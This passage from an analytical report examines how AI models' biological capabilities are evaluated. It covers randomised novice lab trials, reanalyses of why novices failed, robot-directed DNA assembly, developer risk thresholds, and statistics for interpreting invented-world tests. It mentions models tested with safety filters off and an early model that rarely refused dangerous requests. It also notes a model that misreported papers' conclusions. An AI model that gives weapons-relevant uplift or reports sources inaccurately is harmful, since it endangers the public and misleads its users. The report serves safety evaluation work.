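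AI could also help with some of the knowledge that people usually teach by showing. Olvera expects AI systems to give feedback on laboratory handwork from live video. The models in OpenAI's test of everyday laboratory work could already interpret many photographs, but they often made mistakes. In the longer run, robots may do some of the handwork. Olvera notes that today's automated laboratories need experts to calibrate them for each new task, but even the most sceptical specialists she interviewed thought general-purpose machines could eventually make such expertise easier to transfer.

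Finding out how much of this helps in practice takes trials at the bench, such as the one in which the research organisation Active Site gave novices AI help. Collins suggests that scientists could add to this evidence with little effort by reporting how hard an experiment was. For example, a paper might report that the first success took 17 months and about 165 runs, and that each new sample now takes around seven runs. Evaluators could collect the same figures for harmless procedures from novices, graduates and experts, noting why each run failed. A model's reasoning score is a poor guide to how much it could help a group if most of the group's failures come from handwork, but it may be a much better one if they come from problems that nobody in the group can explain.

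## What happened when AI help was tested at the laboratory bench?

In the summer of 2025, Active Site paid 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to spend eight weeks attempting molecular biology. It randomly assigned 77 to work with AI models and the internet, and 76 with the internet alone. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They write that earlier public studies of hands-on work had been small pilots or had covered only short tasks.

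### The trial

Participants practised with a pipette, then worked on four more tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The first three formed the core sequence, which imitates the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used safe materials and kept the tasks separate, so nobody used the product of one task in the next.

Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The staff taught safety but no laboratory techniques. They told participants the goal of each task but not how to reach it, and participants had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The internet group could watch videos and read forums but could not ask anyone questions. The AI group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched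 off. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being randomly assigned to a group.

Active Site registered its main outcome in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. These safeguards matter because the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped pay for the trial and had a representative on its advisory board.

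The main outcome was success at all three core tasks. The ratio in the table is the uplift ratio, which is the rate with AI divided by the rate without it.

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Using a pipette accurately | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Growing cells (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
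| Assembling DNA (core) | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |

Five people completed the core sequence without AI and four completed it with AI. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that with so few completions, one or two lucky participants can change the result. If two more people in the AI group had finished, AI help would have appeared slightly beneficial, with completion rates of 7.8% with AI and 6.6% without it.

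### What the trial can exclude

The data are compatible with effects ranging from AI help cutting the completion rate by three quarters to multiplying it by about two and a half, but they count against a fivefold gain. Active Site had planned the trial around an expected rise from 18.8% to 40.4%, a ratio of 2.15, which is within this range.

At the 95% level, the trial rules out AI help raising the completion rate by more than about 7 percentage points, a third of the 21.6 points the planners expected. So these models did not help many novices finish the sequence in eight weeks, but they could still have doubled a very small chance of finishing.

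The usual formula for planning such a trial shows why the low completion rates did so much damage. To detect a rise from p₁ to p₂, each group needs about

n = 8.57 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

people, where 8.57 corresponds to a 90% chance of detecting the rise with a one-sided test at the 5% level. The expected rates give about 72 people in each group, close to what Active Site recruited. With the actual rate of 6.6%, detecting a doubling would take about 350. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI help had doubled the odds of success, their trial would have detected it only about 36% of the time.

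To extract more information from the data, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model after seeing the results. The model estimates that AI help makes success at a typical task like these 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper end matches that of the main outcome by coincidence, but here it applies to one task instead of a whole sequence. A project that needs several tasks could gain more, because the ratios multiply. If AI help made success 1.42 times as likely at each of three independent tasks, it would make completing all three 2.9 times as likely. In the trial itself, the model's estimate for the core sequence was only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

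### Signs of a modest benefit

The AI group's clearest gain was in growing cells. They succeeded about six days earlier on average, and among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without. That difference is statistically significant, but it excludes people who dropped out, and AI help may have affected who stayed. The researchers also tested several tasks without using a stricter significance threshold for each. With four independent tests at the 5% level, there is about a 19% chance that at least one will look significant by luck.

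The AI group also got further on tasks that it did not finish. The researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed the step. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the steps are not independent. Somebody who reaches the fifth step of a task has also completed the first four, so a few extra people starting a task can produce a lead at every step. A model that accounts for how far each person got puts the probability that AI help improved progress at 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

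Between the second week and the eighth, the AI group's belief that the models were helping fell, while the internet group increasingly believed that AI would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense for work that is easier to show than to describe. This also suggests that the internet group already had a good way to pick up some of the tacit knowledge discussed in the previous section.

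People who used the models more did not clearly do better at growing cells. The estimate suggests a benefit, but its interval includes both a moderate harm and a large gain. People may also have used the models more because they were stuck, so this comparison is weak evidence about whether more AI use would help.

### Bad plans and bad handwork

Both groups did badly at assembling DNA, and the AI group did slightly worse. Before the trial, the researchers had expected AI to help most with this task, raising success from 58.5% to 85.5%. Part of the task is done on a computer, where language models should be strong.

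Hands-on work initially appeared to be the main obstacle. Of the 77 people with AI help, 60 requested materials for the task, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones. Only 12 succeeded, so 44 people seemed to have chosen the right materials but failed at the bench.

In November 2026, SecureBio and the research organisation RAND published a different account, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans. Many participants had requested several components, only some of which were right, so the researchers read the laboratory notebooks to find out what each person had used in their last attempt.

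| Point reached | People remaining | Lost at this point |
|---|---|---|
| Had AI help | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 17 |
| Used the right components | 33 | 27 |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 4 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 17 |

Of the 65 people who failed, 17 never requested materials and 31 used a plan that would have failed however well they carried it out. The other 17 had a workable plan. The share of failures that seems to come from handwork therefore falls from 68% (44 of 65) to 26% (17 of 65).

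Rodriguez and colleagues blame much of this on the AI models, which frequently gave incorrect advice. Hong and colleagues had also noticed that the models often got this part of the task wrong. The AI group submitted its first request for materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to request the right ones. Participants may also have chosen wrongly because they left out important information, misunderstood a good answer or never asked. The internet group did about as well at the whole task, so the problem was probably more that the models failed to improve people's plans than that they made them worse.

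Separating these causes takes a lot of work. METR (2026), the AI evaluation organisation, lists as an open problem how to find a model's wrong advice in hundreds of pages of conversation. Rodriguez and colleagues made this more manageable by choosing a decision that had a known right answer and that they could check against the notebooks.

### What the 41% means

Among the 29 people with a workable plan, 12 succeeded, or 41%. This is a conditional success rate: it describes how often people succeeded given that they had already got the plan right. The success rate for the whole group is the product of the rates at every stage:

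60/77 × 33/60 × 29/33 × 12/29 = 12/77, or 15.6%.

The 41% success rate may overstate how often novices would succeed with perfect advice. The 29 people who reached the last stage did so partly through their own ability, and those who planned carefully may also have worked carefully at the bench. The 31 people with bad plans might have done worse even with correct plans.

Suppose a better model had given all 60 people who requested materials a workable plan. If the extra 31 had then succeeded 41% of the time, the success rate for the whole group would have risen from 16% to 32%. If they had succeeded half as often, it would have risen to 24%. Either gain would be substantial, but most of the group would still have failed. The 41% estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 29 people, with a 95% interval from about 26% to 59%.

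Classifying people by their last attempt adds another uncertainty. Someone could have started with the right components, failed because of poor technique, and then switched to the wrong ones. Their last notebook entry would show a bad plan, although the original problem was technique.

Even so, the reanalysis weakens the most reassuring interpretation of the trial, that a lack of hands-on skill would hold novices back however good the models became. Growing cells, which people usually learn from a mentor, was the core task that novices managed best, and more than half of them succeeded without AI. Rodriguez and colleagues write that 2026 models handle poorly written questions better than the 2025 models did and no longer make several of the same serious mistakes. The researchers conclude that a new trial could find greater uplift. That prediction is reasonable, but it is based on the quality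 of the models' advice, not on what anyone has done with it. It also fits the view SecureBio expressed in October, that people overrate tacit knowledge as a barrier.

### Novices on computer-based tasks

Models from the same period had a much larger effect when the work was done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity, and allowed up to 13 hours for some of them. Novices with AI help were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

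The ratio is large partly because the starting point was low. The critical essay *Novice Uplift?* gives accuracy of about 5% without AI and 17% with it, so novices with AI help were still wrong about five times out of six. Yet they beat experts on three of the four sets where a comparison was possible. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use AI or consult colleagues, so their scores probably understate what they could do in ordinary work.

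The sample was small. Forty-seven people with scientific or technical backgrounds did the programming tasks, usually one each. Ten people without such backgrounds did the written questions over two months, alternating between working with AI and without it. Alternating helps account for differences between people, but ten people are too few to represent novices in general. Some participants had also evaluated language models before, which may have made them better than most novices at getting useful answers.

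The September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* compares this result with Active Site's trial and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. The choice of models can't explain the difference, since both studies included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. But the reanalysis complicates the review's explanation, because many of Active Site's participants failed at a choice they could have made entirely on a computer.

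A better explanation may be that test questions define more of the problem in advance. A novice answering a test question already knows there is a decision to make. In the laboratory, participants had to recognise the decision themselves, gather the relevant details and give them to the model. They could then lose several days before discovering that the answer was wrong.

AI help does not always improve performance on computer-based tasks either. The review also describes two earlier studies in which people planned biological attacks on paper. An OpenAI evaluation of 100 people found at most a mild, non-significant benefit from GPT-4, and a RAND exercise found no significant difference in viability between plans made with and without AI help. Both studies used older models and assessed whole plans instead of answers to defined questions.

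Zhang and colleagues also found that models working alone often did better than novices using them. A novice may reject a correct answer, accept a wrong one or ask the wrong question. Testing a model alone can therefore overstate what a novice will achieve with it, even when the subject matter is the same.

### A robot instead of a novice's hands

An AI agent can also direct a machine. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on three biology tasks. Two of the tasks use well-documented methods, and in one of these the agent writes a program for a laboratory robot. The third has no published method, so the agent has to work one out by reasoning.

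The agents did best on the documented tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored perfectly in all ten of their runs on the robot task, and Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect score on the other documented task. The agents scored lowest on the task that needed new reasoning, but every model tested beat the median expert on it.

Difficulty alone does not seem to explain the models' weaker results on that task, because experts found the two about equally hard, averaging 22% on it and 20% on the robot task. This evidence is only suggestive, since about a dozen experts took each task and one task cannot represent all new research. Several leading models also refused that task completely, so its results come from a narrower group of models.

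The researchers then tried the robot task in a real laboratory, with a harmless commercial kit. A person gave OpenAI's o4-mini-high the manufacturer's instructions and photographs of the robot's deck, and told it what was in each container. The model calculated the volumes and wrote the program. When the program would not start, the person passed on the exact error message, and the model consistently corrected the problem in one try. All three experiments produced the intended DNA.

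Three successes are encouraging, but a system that works only 60% of the time would succeed three times in a row about one time in five. The model did better in the laboratory than in simulation, the opposite of what happened in the colour-mixing experiments described earlier. This is probably because somebody in the laboratory always tried to run the program and reported the errors, while in simulation the model often did not check its work thoroughly.

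Active Site's participants also had access to o4-mini, yet AI help did not improve their success at assembling DNA. The robot experiment avoided most of their problems because the kit came with suitable components, the person prompting the model gave it the right information, and the robot did the pipetting. The same model can therefore look very capable or nearly useless, depending on who defines the problem and who carries out the work.

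### Bench evidence on newer models

As of early December 2026, no published randomised trial appears to have repeated Active Site's experiment with 2026 models. Participants had access to GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks of the trial. The result therefore reflects the help novices could get in mid-2025, and the models have improved a great deal since.

Tests that didn't involve novices suggest that a new trial might turn out differently. Ellison and colleagues found that recent gains on biology tests were concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real-world risk. In OpenAI's test, GPT-6 Astra interpreted everyday results much better than its predecessor. But it did less well on the laboratory decisions that Reilly and colleagues collected, which suggests that its advice would still contain mistakes a novice might not catch.

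Bench trials are slow to organise, which makes it difficult to keep up with new models. According to METR, Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took the full attention of four people for more than a year. Some written biology tests cost a comparable amount, including one estimated at $2.9 million. However, developers can rerun a written test on every new model, while a bench trial needs new participants each time.

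Forecasters expected a large gain in a future trial to mean a smaller increase in danger. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is consistent with bench ability being only one of several things an attacker needs. However, the estimate is an opinion about a hypothetical result, and the forecasters' earlier predictions were too high. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core sequence.

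### What the trials imply for invented worlds

None of these researchers gave their models an invented-world test, so their results cannot show whether scores on such tests predict success at the bench. Active Site studied people using AI for documented work, not an agent working alone on something new.

The trials give some reason to doubt that an invented-world score would predict uplift for novices. Active Site chose its models because they did well on biology tests, including tests of laboratory procedures and of the kind of DNA work in the trial. Good scores on these closely related tests did not lead to a clear gain at the bench. Invented-world tasks have much less in common with the work, so there is little reason to expect them to predict better. This is only one comparison, though, and participants could switch freely between models. Even if high scores on a test don't lead to a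 large gain, the test could still correctly predict which model would help most.

ABC-Bench adds some evidence for the earlier warning about low scores. If agents are better at applying documented methods than at finding new ones, an invented-world test measures the skill they are weaker at.

In Active Site's trial, however, participants who scored higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at growing cells. Near the end of the trial, 127 participants took the test, which uses abstract patterns and requires no knowledge of biology. It is the closest thing in the trial to an invented-world task, although people took it and not AI models. Each additional standard deviation on the test multiplied the odds of success by 1.91 (95% interval 1.24 to 2.94), which would raise a 60% chance of success to about 74%. Prior biology experience, which was low for nearly everyone,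 did not predict success. General reasoning therefore seems to help with documented work too, perhaps because novices have to interpret instructions and work out why an attempt failed.

If a model's reasoning could substitute for a person's, the person's reasoning score should predict success less strongly when they have AI help. The score predicted success about equally strongly in both groups, with odds ratios of 1.84 with AI and 1.95 without. The trial was too small to rule out a considerable difference, and newer models may reason better about a failed experiment or explain their reasoning more clearly. So far, there is evidence that a person's abstract reasoning predicts some success at the bench, but none that a model's abstract reasoning does.

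Finding out whether invented-world scores predict novices' success at the bench would require a trial that compares several models. Researchers could choose six models with different invented-world scores, assign each to a different group of novices doing harmless work, and test how well each model answers the questions that novices really ask. They could then check which of the two scores better predicts success. With 350 people in each group, and at Active Site's cost of about $12,400 per participant, the trial would cost roughly $26 million. Measuring progress through individual steps would require fewer people, because success rates for steps are closer to 50%, but Active Site warns that these rates are a less direct guide to finishing a whole project. Recruiting biology graduates would also help, since more of them would finish.

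## What may an evaluator infer from a pass or a failure?

If a model passes a test in an invented world, a safety evaluator can infer that it has a dangerous ability only if the tested skill is sufficient by itself for the hazardous work to succeed. The evaluator can infer from a failure that the model lacks the ability only if the skill is necessary for that work.

### Necessary, sufficient or neither

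The answer depends on the kind of work and on who does it.

| Hazard | Is invented-world skill necessary? | Is it sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| Documented work by a novice with AI help | No, because instructions and known fixes can take its place | No, because the novice still needs materials and practised hands |
| New research by experts with AI help | No, because the experts can supply it themselves | No, because the project also needs knowledge of the field |
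| New research with AI in place of scarce experts | Mostly | No, for both of these reasons |

The last row includes "mostly" because a team could also reach a new result by testing thousands of candidates until one worked, without finding a law.

Anthropic's own decisions show that failure in an invented world is little evidence of how a model will perform on documented work. Claude Fable 5.1 failed 42 of the 80 worlds in *Unsatz*. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the two are the same model with different safeguards, and the company treats it as able to give significant help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a known weapon. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long planning tasks in virology, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. The company describes its classification as conservative, so the classification doesn't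 prove that the model is dangerous. But an evaluator who inferred from the 42 failures that the model was safe would have reached the opposite conclusion from the people who tested it on biology.

A pass does not establish success at the bench either. Active Site's novices got no clear benefit from models that had done well on closely related biology tests, and performance can drop well before any laboratory work begins. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to choose suitable software for biological tasks. Many scored about 80% when the question named a function, but every model did worse when it described a realistic project. Refusals explain only part of the drop, because models that answered nearly everything also did worse. Agents could often run two of the programs, but most did not succeed every time, often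 because they mishandled data. Giving them more biological detail did not reliably help. An invented world has even less context than the questions on which these models did best.

Even where the skill is necessary, an agent that reasons well may still fail a particular test of it because it can't express its idea in the test's modelling language.

### How far one result should move an estimate

A result that cannot settle a question may still be worth something. Bayes' rule shows how much. Let p be the evaluator's initial probability that a model is capable of serious help with new hazardous research, a the chance that a capable model passes the test, and b the chance that any other model passes. Then

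probability after a pass = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

probability after a failure = p·(1 − a) / (p·(1 − a) + (1 − p)·(1 − b)).

Suppose, for illustration, that an evaluator initially thinks a model has a 30% chance of being capable, and that capable models pass 90% of the time while others pass 50% of the time. A pass raises the estimate to 0.27/0.62, or about 44%. A failure lowers it to 0.03/0.38, or about 8%.

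The table compares this case with two others that have the same starting estimate. In the second, the test uses an altered law, and both groups of models pass less often because the law conflicts with what they remember. In the third, the evaluator is worried about documented work, so "capable" means able to help with that work, and capable models pass only slightly more often than the rest.

| Case | Capable models that pass | Other models that pass | Estimate after a pass | Estimate after a failure |
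|---|---|---|---|---|
| New research, unfamiliar world | 90% | 50% | 44% | 8% |
| New research, altered law | 50% | 20% | 52% | 21% |
| Documented work, unfamiliar world | 60% | 50% | 34% | 26% |

A failure is much less reassuring when a task uses an altered law instead of a real one, because half of the capable models fail too. A pass is also slightly more worrying on such a task, because few less capable models pass. For documented work, neither result changes the estimate of a model's ability much.

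Whether 8% is low enough depends on what a mistake would cost. Let C be the cost of putting unnecessary safeguards on a harmless model and L the cost of leaving a dangerous one without them. Safeguards are worthwhile when

p > C / (C + L).

If L is five times C, the limit is 17%, so a failure in the unfamiliar world would justify removing the safeguards, but a failure with the altered law would not. If L is twenty times C, the limit is about 5%, and the evaluator should keep the safeguards after any result in the table. For a catastrophic harm, L is presumably much more than twenty times C, so a single invented-world test would rarely change the decision.

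Repeating the test helps less when failures can share a cause. If failures were independent, three in a row in the first case would cut the estimate from 30% to about 0.3%. But if there is a 5% chance of a fault in the set-up that makes every model fail, and the 90% and 50% pass rates already include this risk, three failures leave the estimate at about 12%, which is higher than after one failure. A long run of failures is unusual even for weak models and suggests a fault in the test, which the evaluator should look for before drawing any conclusion about the model.

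### What developers use instead

There is no sign that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind uses a fully invented world to decide whether a model is dangerous. The evidence is clearest for Anthropic, which lists the chemical and biological tests it used for Mythos 5.1. It has one threshold for known weapons (CB-1) and another for new ones (CB-2). A model crosses CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists that such a project would otherwise need.

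One of the CB-2 tests comes close to an invented world. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics supplies unpublished RNA sequences, each with a score from an unidentified measurement. The agent has to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that score highly. It cannot look up the answer, but unlike an agent in *Unsatz*, it works from a fixed dataset and cannot choose experiments.

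Dyno has given this task to 57 people since 2018. Mythos 5.1's average over eight attempts beat the 75th percentile of these people on design and the 90th on prediction. It improved on every measure when it was given more time and reports on eight attempts by an earlier model. Anthropic concluded that the model matches the top performers in the American labour market on this kind of task, but called the test "necessary but insufficient" and decided the model does not cross CB-2.

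The company gave more weight to experts who worked with the model. They found that it rarely had new ideas, accepted weak framings of a problem, sometimes misreported papers' conclusions, and was overconfident in its estimates. Biology experts gave it a median of 2 out of 4 for uplift, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time. Of three chemistry experts, two found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it 0. With ratings that far apart, another panel might easily have reached a different average.

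An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees with the decision but objects that it may depend on fewer than ten experts. It also estimates that the people who took the RNA task had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model's score may understate its ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks after the one for Mythos 5.1, reaches the same decision because several of the same weaknesses remain.

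For the later Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had teams use the model to write research plans in 16 hours. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the graders' estimate that reproducing the plans without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for plans written with Opus 5.5. No plan so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model evidently saves a lot of time in writing plans, but graders don't expect those plans to work. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of CB-2 but wants to know what number would have met that threshold.

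OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also separates two levels of danger, listing one set of evaluations for High biological capability, another for Critical, and some further assessments that are only informational. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both GPT-6.2 models are rated High, meaning that they could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a specialised biology model, names tests covering laboratory protocols, troubleshooting and predictions of how proteins and viruses behave.

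Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's descriptions of several newer tests. In one, from Sequitur Research, GPT-6.2 Astra runs a simulated laboratory without human help. It has to modify three harmless organisms, recover from mistakes and interpret the results, in a project that would take weeks in a real laboratory. The test simulates real biology, so the model can use its existing knowledge. OpenAI has not yet decided what score on this test would be concerning. The company also asked two experts in pandemic science to try to get dangerous new ideas out of the model, and they found that it struggled to combine known concepts creatively.

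Google DeepMind starts with scenarios in which a model could give attackers meaningful uplift. According to its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, the company identifies these using public literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own experts' judgment, and considers the resulting estimates of harm highly uncertain. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* then sets capability levels for misuse, including chemical and biological misuse.

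When the evidence is unclear, developers have sometimes added safeguards without first confirming a danger. Anthropic strengthened its protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with basic scientific training. *ChatGPT agent* reports that OpenAI treated that system as High without definitive evidence that it could help a novice do severe harm. Under this approach, a test changes the decision mainly when it can rule out a danger, which is what invented-world tests do least well.

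### An early signal or a distraction

Evaluators could still use invented worlds to decide when a model needs closer examination. Anthropic's experts noticed a lack of new ideas, which resembles the main cause of failure in *Unsatz*, where agents usually had enough data but not the right equations. Experts currently judge this weakness by hand. The outside review of Mythos 5.1 warns that such slow and subjective work may become impractical as models improve, and calls for automated tests of whatever limits attackers. An invented-world test is automatic, contains nothing dangerous, and is easy to replace with a harder one once models can solve it.

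A sudden jump in invented-world scores could also trigger an assessment of a model. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes keeping thresholds like CB-2 as red lines and adding warning levels below them, based on which bottlenecks a model has reduced. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* already includes a version of this idea, Tracked Capability Levels, which trigger an assessment before a model reaches a critical level. Using score jumps this way might help with a problem Mowshowitz raises, that current methods may not catch a sudden change in biological ability before it arrives.

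The objection is that a warning signal is useful only if it rises when the danger does. GPT-6 recovered far more hidden laws than GPT-5.5 but fitted real data only slightly better, so an alarm based on hidden laws would have gone off with little reason. Invented-world tasks also miss two of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. They don't test whether a model reports papers accurately, and they test little of its strategic judgment, so a model could fix both weaknesses without any change in its score. The experts who tested GPT-6.2 Astra were also concerned with how well it combines known ideas, which invented worlds are designed to make useless.

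More direct tests can also avoid recall. In OpenAI's Bio-Probe, which Turner describes, a model predicts whether real experiments supported a hypothesis. The test uses 21 results that seven academics have not yet made public. With so few results, the margin of error on a yes-or-no score would be about 21 percentage points, but more academics could contribute. Direct tests can also be quick. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that the organisation delivered preliminary findings four days after getting access to the model on 26 October. SecureBio found mixed changes in biological ability and no clear step up. It also found that an early version of the model with its outer filters turned off rarely refused a dangerous type of request, which an invented-world task would not have revealed. OpenAI then corrected the problem.

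These objections rule out using invented worlds in place of direct tests, but not using them as an extra warning. If a jump in scores can only bring direct tests forward, and a low score can never cancel one, then a false warning wastes some testing time and a missed warning leaves the evaluator no worse off than without the invented worlds. Invented worlds become a distraction when they take money or staff from direct tests, or when a developer presents low scores as evidence of safety.

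### A validation study on harmless science

Researchers could measure how reliable the alarm is by giving the same agents four versions of one harmless problem, such as predicting how fast baker's yeast grows at different temperatures and levels of sugar and salt.

| Version | Where the results come from | What it adds to the version before |
|---|---|---|
| Invented world | A made-up law for an imaginary organism | |
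| Fitted simulator | Equations fitted to real yeast data | Real behaviour, which the agent may know about |
| Archived records | Measurements that a laboratory has already made | Real noise, faults and gaps |
| Bench task | New cultures that technicians grow on request | New mistakes, and the chance to investigate them |

Everything else should stay the same across the four versions, which it did not in SciLaws-Bench. An archive can return only what somebody recorded, so all four versions should offer the same list of conditions. Agents should also get the same number of experiments and the same task of predicting growth under conditions they haven't seen. At the bench, technicians should follow each agent's instructions without knowing which model wrote them. The design deliberately excludes novices' hands-on work because the study concerns the agent's reasoning.

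The study could then show at which step invented-world scores stop predicting results. If they predict results in the fitted simulator but not in the archive, real noise and faults are the likely reason. If they predict results in the archive but not at the bench, the difficulty is probably in dealing with new problems as they arise.

A reasonable target is a correlation of 0.5 between invented-world scores and bench results. Squared, this is 0.25, the share of variation that Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a useful proxy should explain. To have an 80% chance (80% power) of detecting a correlation r at the usual 5% level, the study needs about

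n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / z)² + 3 models, where z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)).

For r = 0.5, z is 0.549 and n is 29 agents. Controlling for general capability raises n to 30. If each agent worked on three problems with 20 experiments each, technicians would have to carry out 1,800 experiments. At half an hour each, these would take 900 hours, or about five months' work for one person.

Thirty models are enough only if the scores are reliable. If luck accounts for 30% of the variation in both scores, a true correlation of 0.5 will look like 0.35, and the study will need about 60 models. Giving each model more problems would reduce the effect of luck, but would add to the technicians' work.

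The control for general capability could change the result considerably. If A is the invented-world score, B the bench result and G an index of general capability, the correlation that remains after removing the effect of G is

r(A, B | G) = (r(A, B) − r(A, G)·r(B, G)) / √((1 − r(A, G)²)(1 − r(B, G)²)).

Suppose that scores on the invented-world task and the real task have a correlation of 0.75, and that each has a correlation of 0.8 with general capability. Controlling for general capability reduces the correlation between the two tasks to 0.31. A dozen models would probably be enough to detect a correlation of 0.75, but detecting one of 0.31 would take about 83. Epoch AI's capability index could serve as the measure of general capability, though any such index is imprecise. On Anthropic's own version of the index, Mythos 5.1 scores 162, with a 95% interval from 158 to 169. An imprecise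 index removes too little of the effect of general capability, which makes the invented-world task look like a better predictor than it is.

The hardest requirement to meet is independence. Models from one family share training data and methods, so a second model from the same developer adds less information than a model from a new one. At the extreme, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 would look like two models in a spreadsheet but are one. If a study has n models in families of m, the number of independent models that would be equally informative is roughly

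n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ(A)·ρ(B)),

where ρ(A) is how strongly the scores of two models from the same family correlate on the invented world, and ρ(B) is the same for the bench task. With 30 models in five families of six, and a correlation of 0.7 on each, the result is about 9. A study with 9 independent models has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it is above about 0.8. If it found nothing, a moderate and useful relationship could still exist.

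There are few leading developers, so researchers can't solve the problem by adding more model families. They can instead compare each model with its predecessor and check whether a gain in the invented world comes with a gain in real laboratory work. This removes the effect of whatever the models in a family have in common. Five families of six models each provide 25 such comparisons, although neighbouring comparisons share a model and so aren't fully independent. Researchers should also report results for each problem, since SciLaws-Bench found a correlation of 0.83 across models but only 0.06 across the problems that one model attempted.
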